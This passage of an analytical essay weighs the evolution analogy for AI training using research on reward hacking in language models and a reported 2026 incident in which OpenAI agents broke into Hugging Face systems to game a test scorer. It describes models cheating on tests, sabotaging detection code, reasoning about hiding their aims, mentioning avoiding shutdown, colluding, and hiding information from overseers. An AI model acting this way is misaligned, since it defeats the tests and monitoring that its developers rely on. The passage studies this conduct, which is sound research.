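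The critic from 2026 thinks people should stop arguing about analogies altogether. A forecast of the casualties in a particular war can begin with the average of past wars, but detailed knowledge of that war should soon outweigh the average. Evolution might have been a reasonable starting point for thinking about AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the AI company Mechanize similarly complains that the book's arguments don't rest on evidence.

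Another reader replied that the argument doesn't depend on evolution. A system can reach a high score in many ways, and we can't tell from the score alone which one it found. We therefore can't be sure how the system will behave in new circumstances without studying it further. Human evolution is just the best-known example of this. That version of the expectation claim survives every objection in this dispute, but it is much weaker than the original. It gives developers a reason to check what their systems have learned, but not to assume the worst beforehand.

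### What trained models pursue

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how a habit of cheating spreads. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. For example, a program could stop early and send the signal for success, so that it appeared to pass tests it had never run.

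The model learned to cheat on tests, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans, and it reasoned about hiding its real aims from its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own cheating-detection project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still often behaved badly on longer tasks.

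Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider bad behaviour, even though the model cheated just as readily. This is the most informative result for the evolution comparison, because the same rewarded behaviour affected the model's character differently depending on what the behaviour meant. A likely explanation is that human writing links cheating with dishonest people, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions also learns other traits associated with dishonesty. If so, these traits are correlates of the rewarded behaviour, but the correlation comes from culture, and a list of what the scoring program rewarded would not include them.

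The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that made cheating easy, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) found something similar with much milder material. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as by filling a piece of writing with the words a grader was looking for. In new situations, the model preferred graders who knew less. It also sometimes gave answers about ruling over people or avoiding being shut down, though the examples never mentioned either.

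Both experiments support the claim that training can give a model goals or habits that its developers didn't choose. They provide less support for the stronger comparison with evolution, because the models' new behaviour was understandably related to what researchers had rewarded, and one extra instruction changed that behaviour.

Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.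 According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

This is almost the reverse of the human case, in which people mostly ignore the measure that shaped them and pursue other things. These agents seem to have put great weight on a score, at the expense of what OpenAI wanted from them. Natural selection has no counterpart to this gap between score and intentions, because it has no intentions. Someone who expected AI to repeat human evolution would have predicted agents that mostly ignored their scores.

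However, passing tests may be only a correlate of reward. If OpenAI was only measuring the agents, a pass brought them no reward, so they were acting on something they had acquired in earlier training. That would make them more like people who eat chocolate than like people who want as many descendants as possible. It is hard to tell from what the agents wrote whether they had a goal of scoring well or a habit of finding whatever a scorer will accept.

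Some of the behaviour doesn't fit the pursuit of a score. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their own chances to benefit the group. One wrote that it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. A METR researcher who had not worked on the report said the group had developed its own dialect and hierarchy. If that description is right, cultural transmission may explain part of what happened, because agents were getting reasons for acting from one another as well as from their training. But the group lasted only days and the agents started out very similar, so it resembles human culture only distantly.

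The agents did not all behave alike. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that recognized another agent's actions as malicious and decided not to take part. In a reply to Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by one of the investigators, a commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. This explains most of the cheating, but it explains less well why an agent would accept its own failure, unless it had come to see the task as belonging to the whole group.

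The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and couldn't read all the records themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their conclusions about the agents' motives are therefore provisional, though the agents' long effort to fool the scorer is better established.

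Their findings also do not show how training produced those motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded this kind of behaviour, or whether it appeared unexpectedly. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
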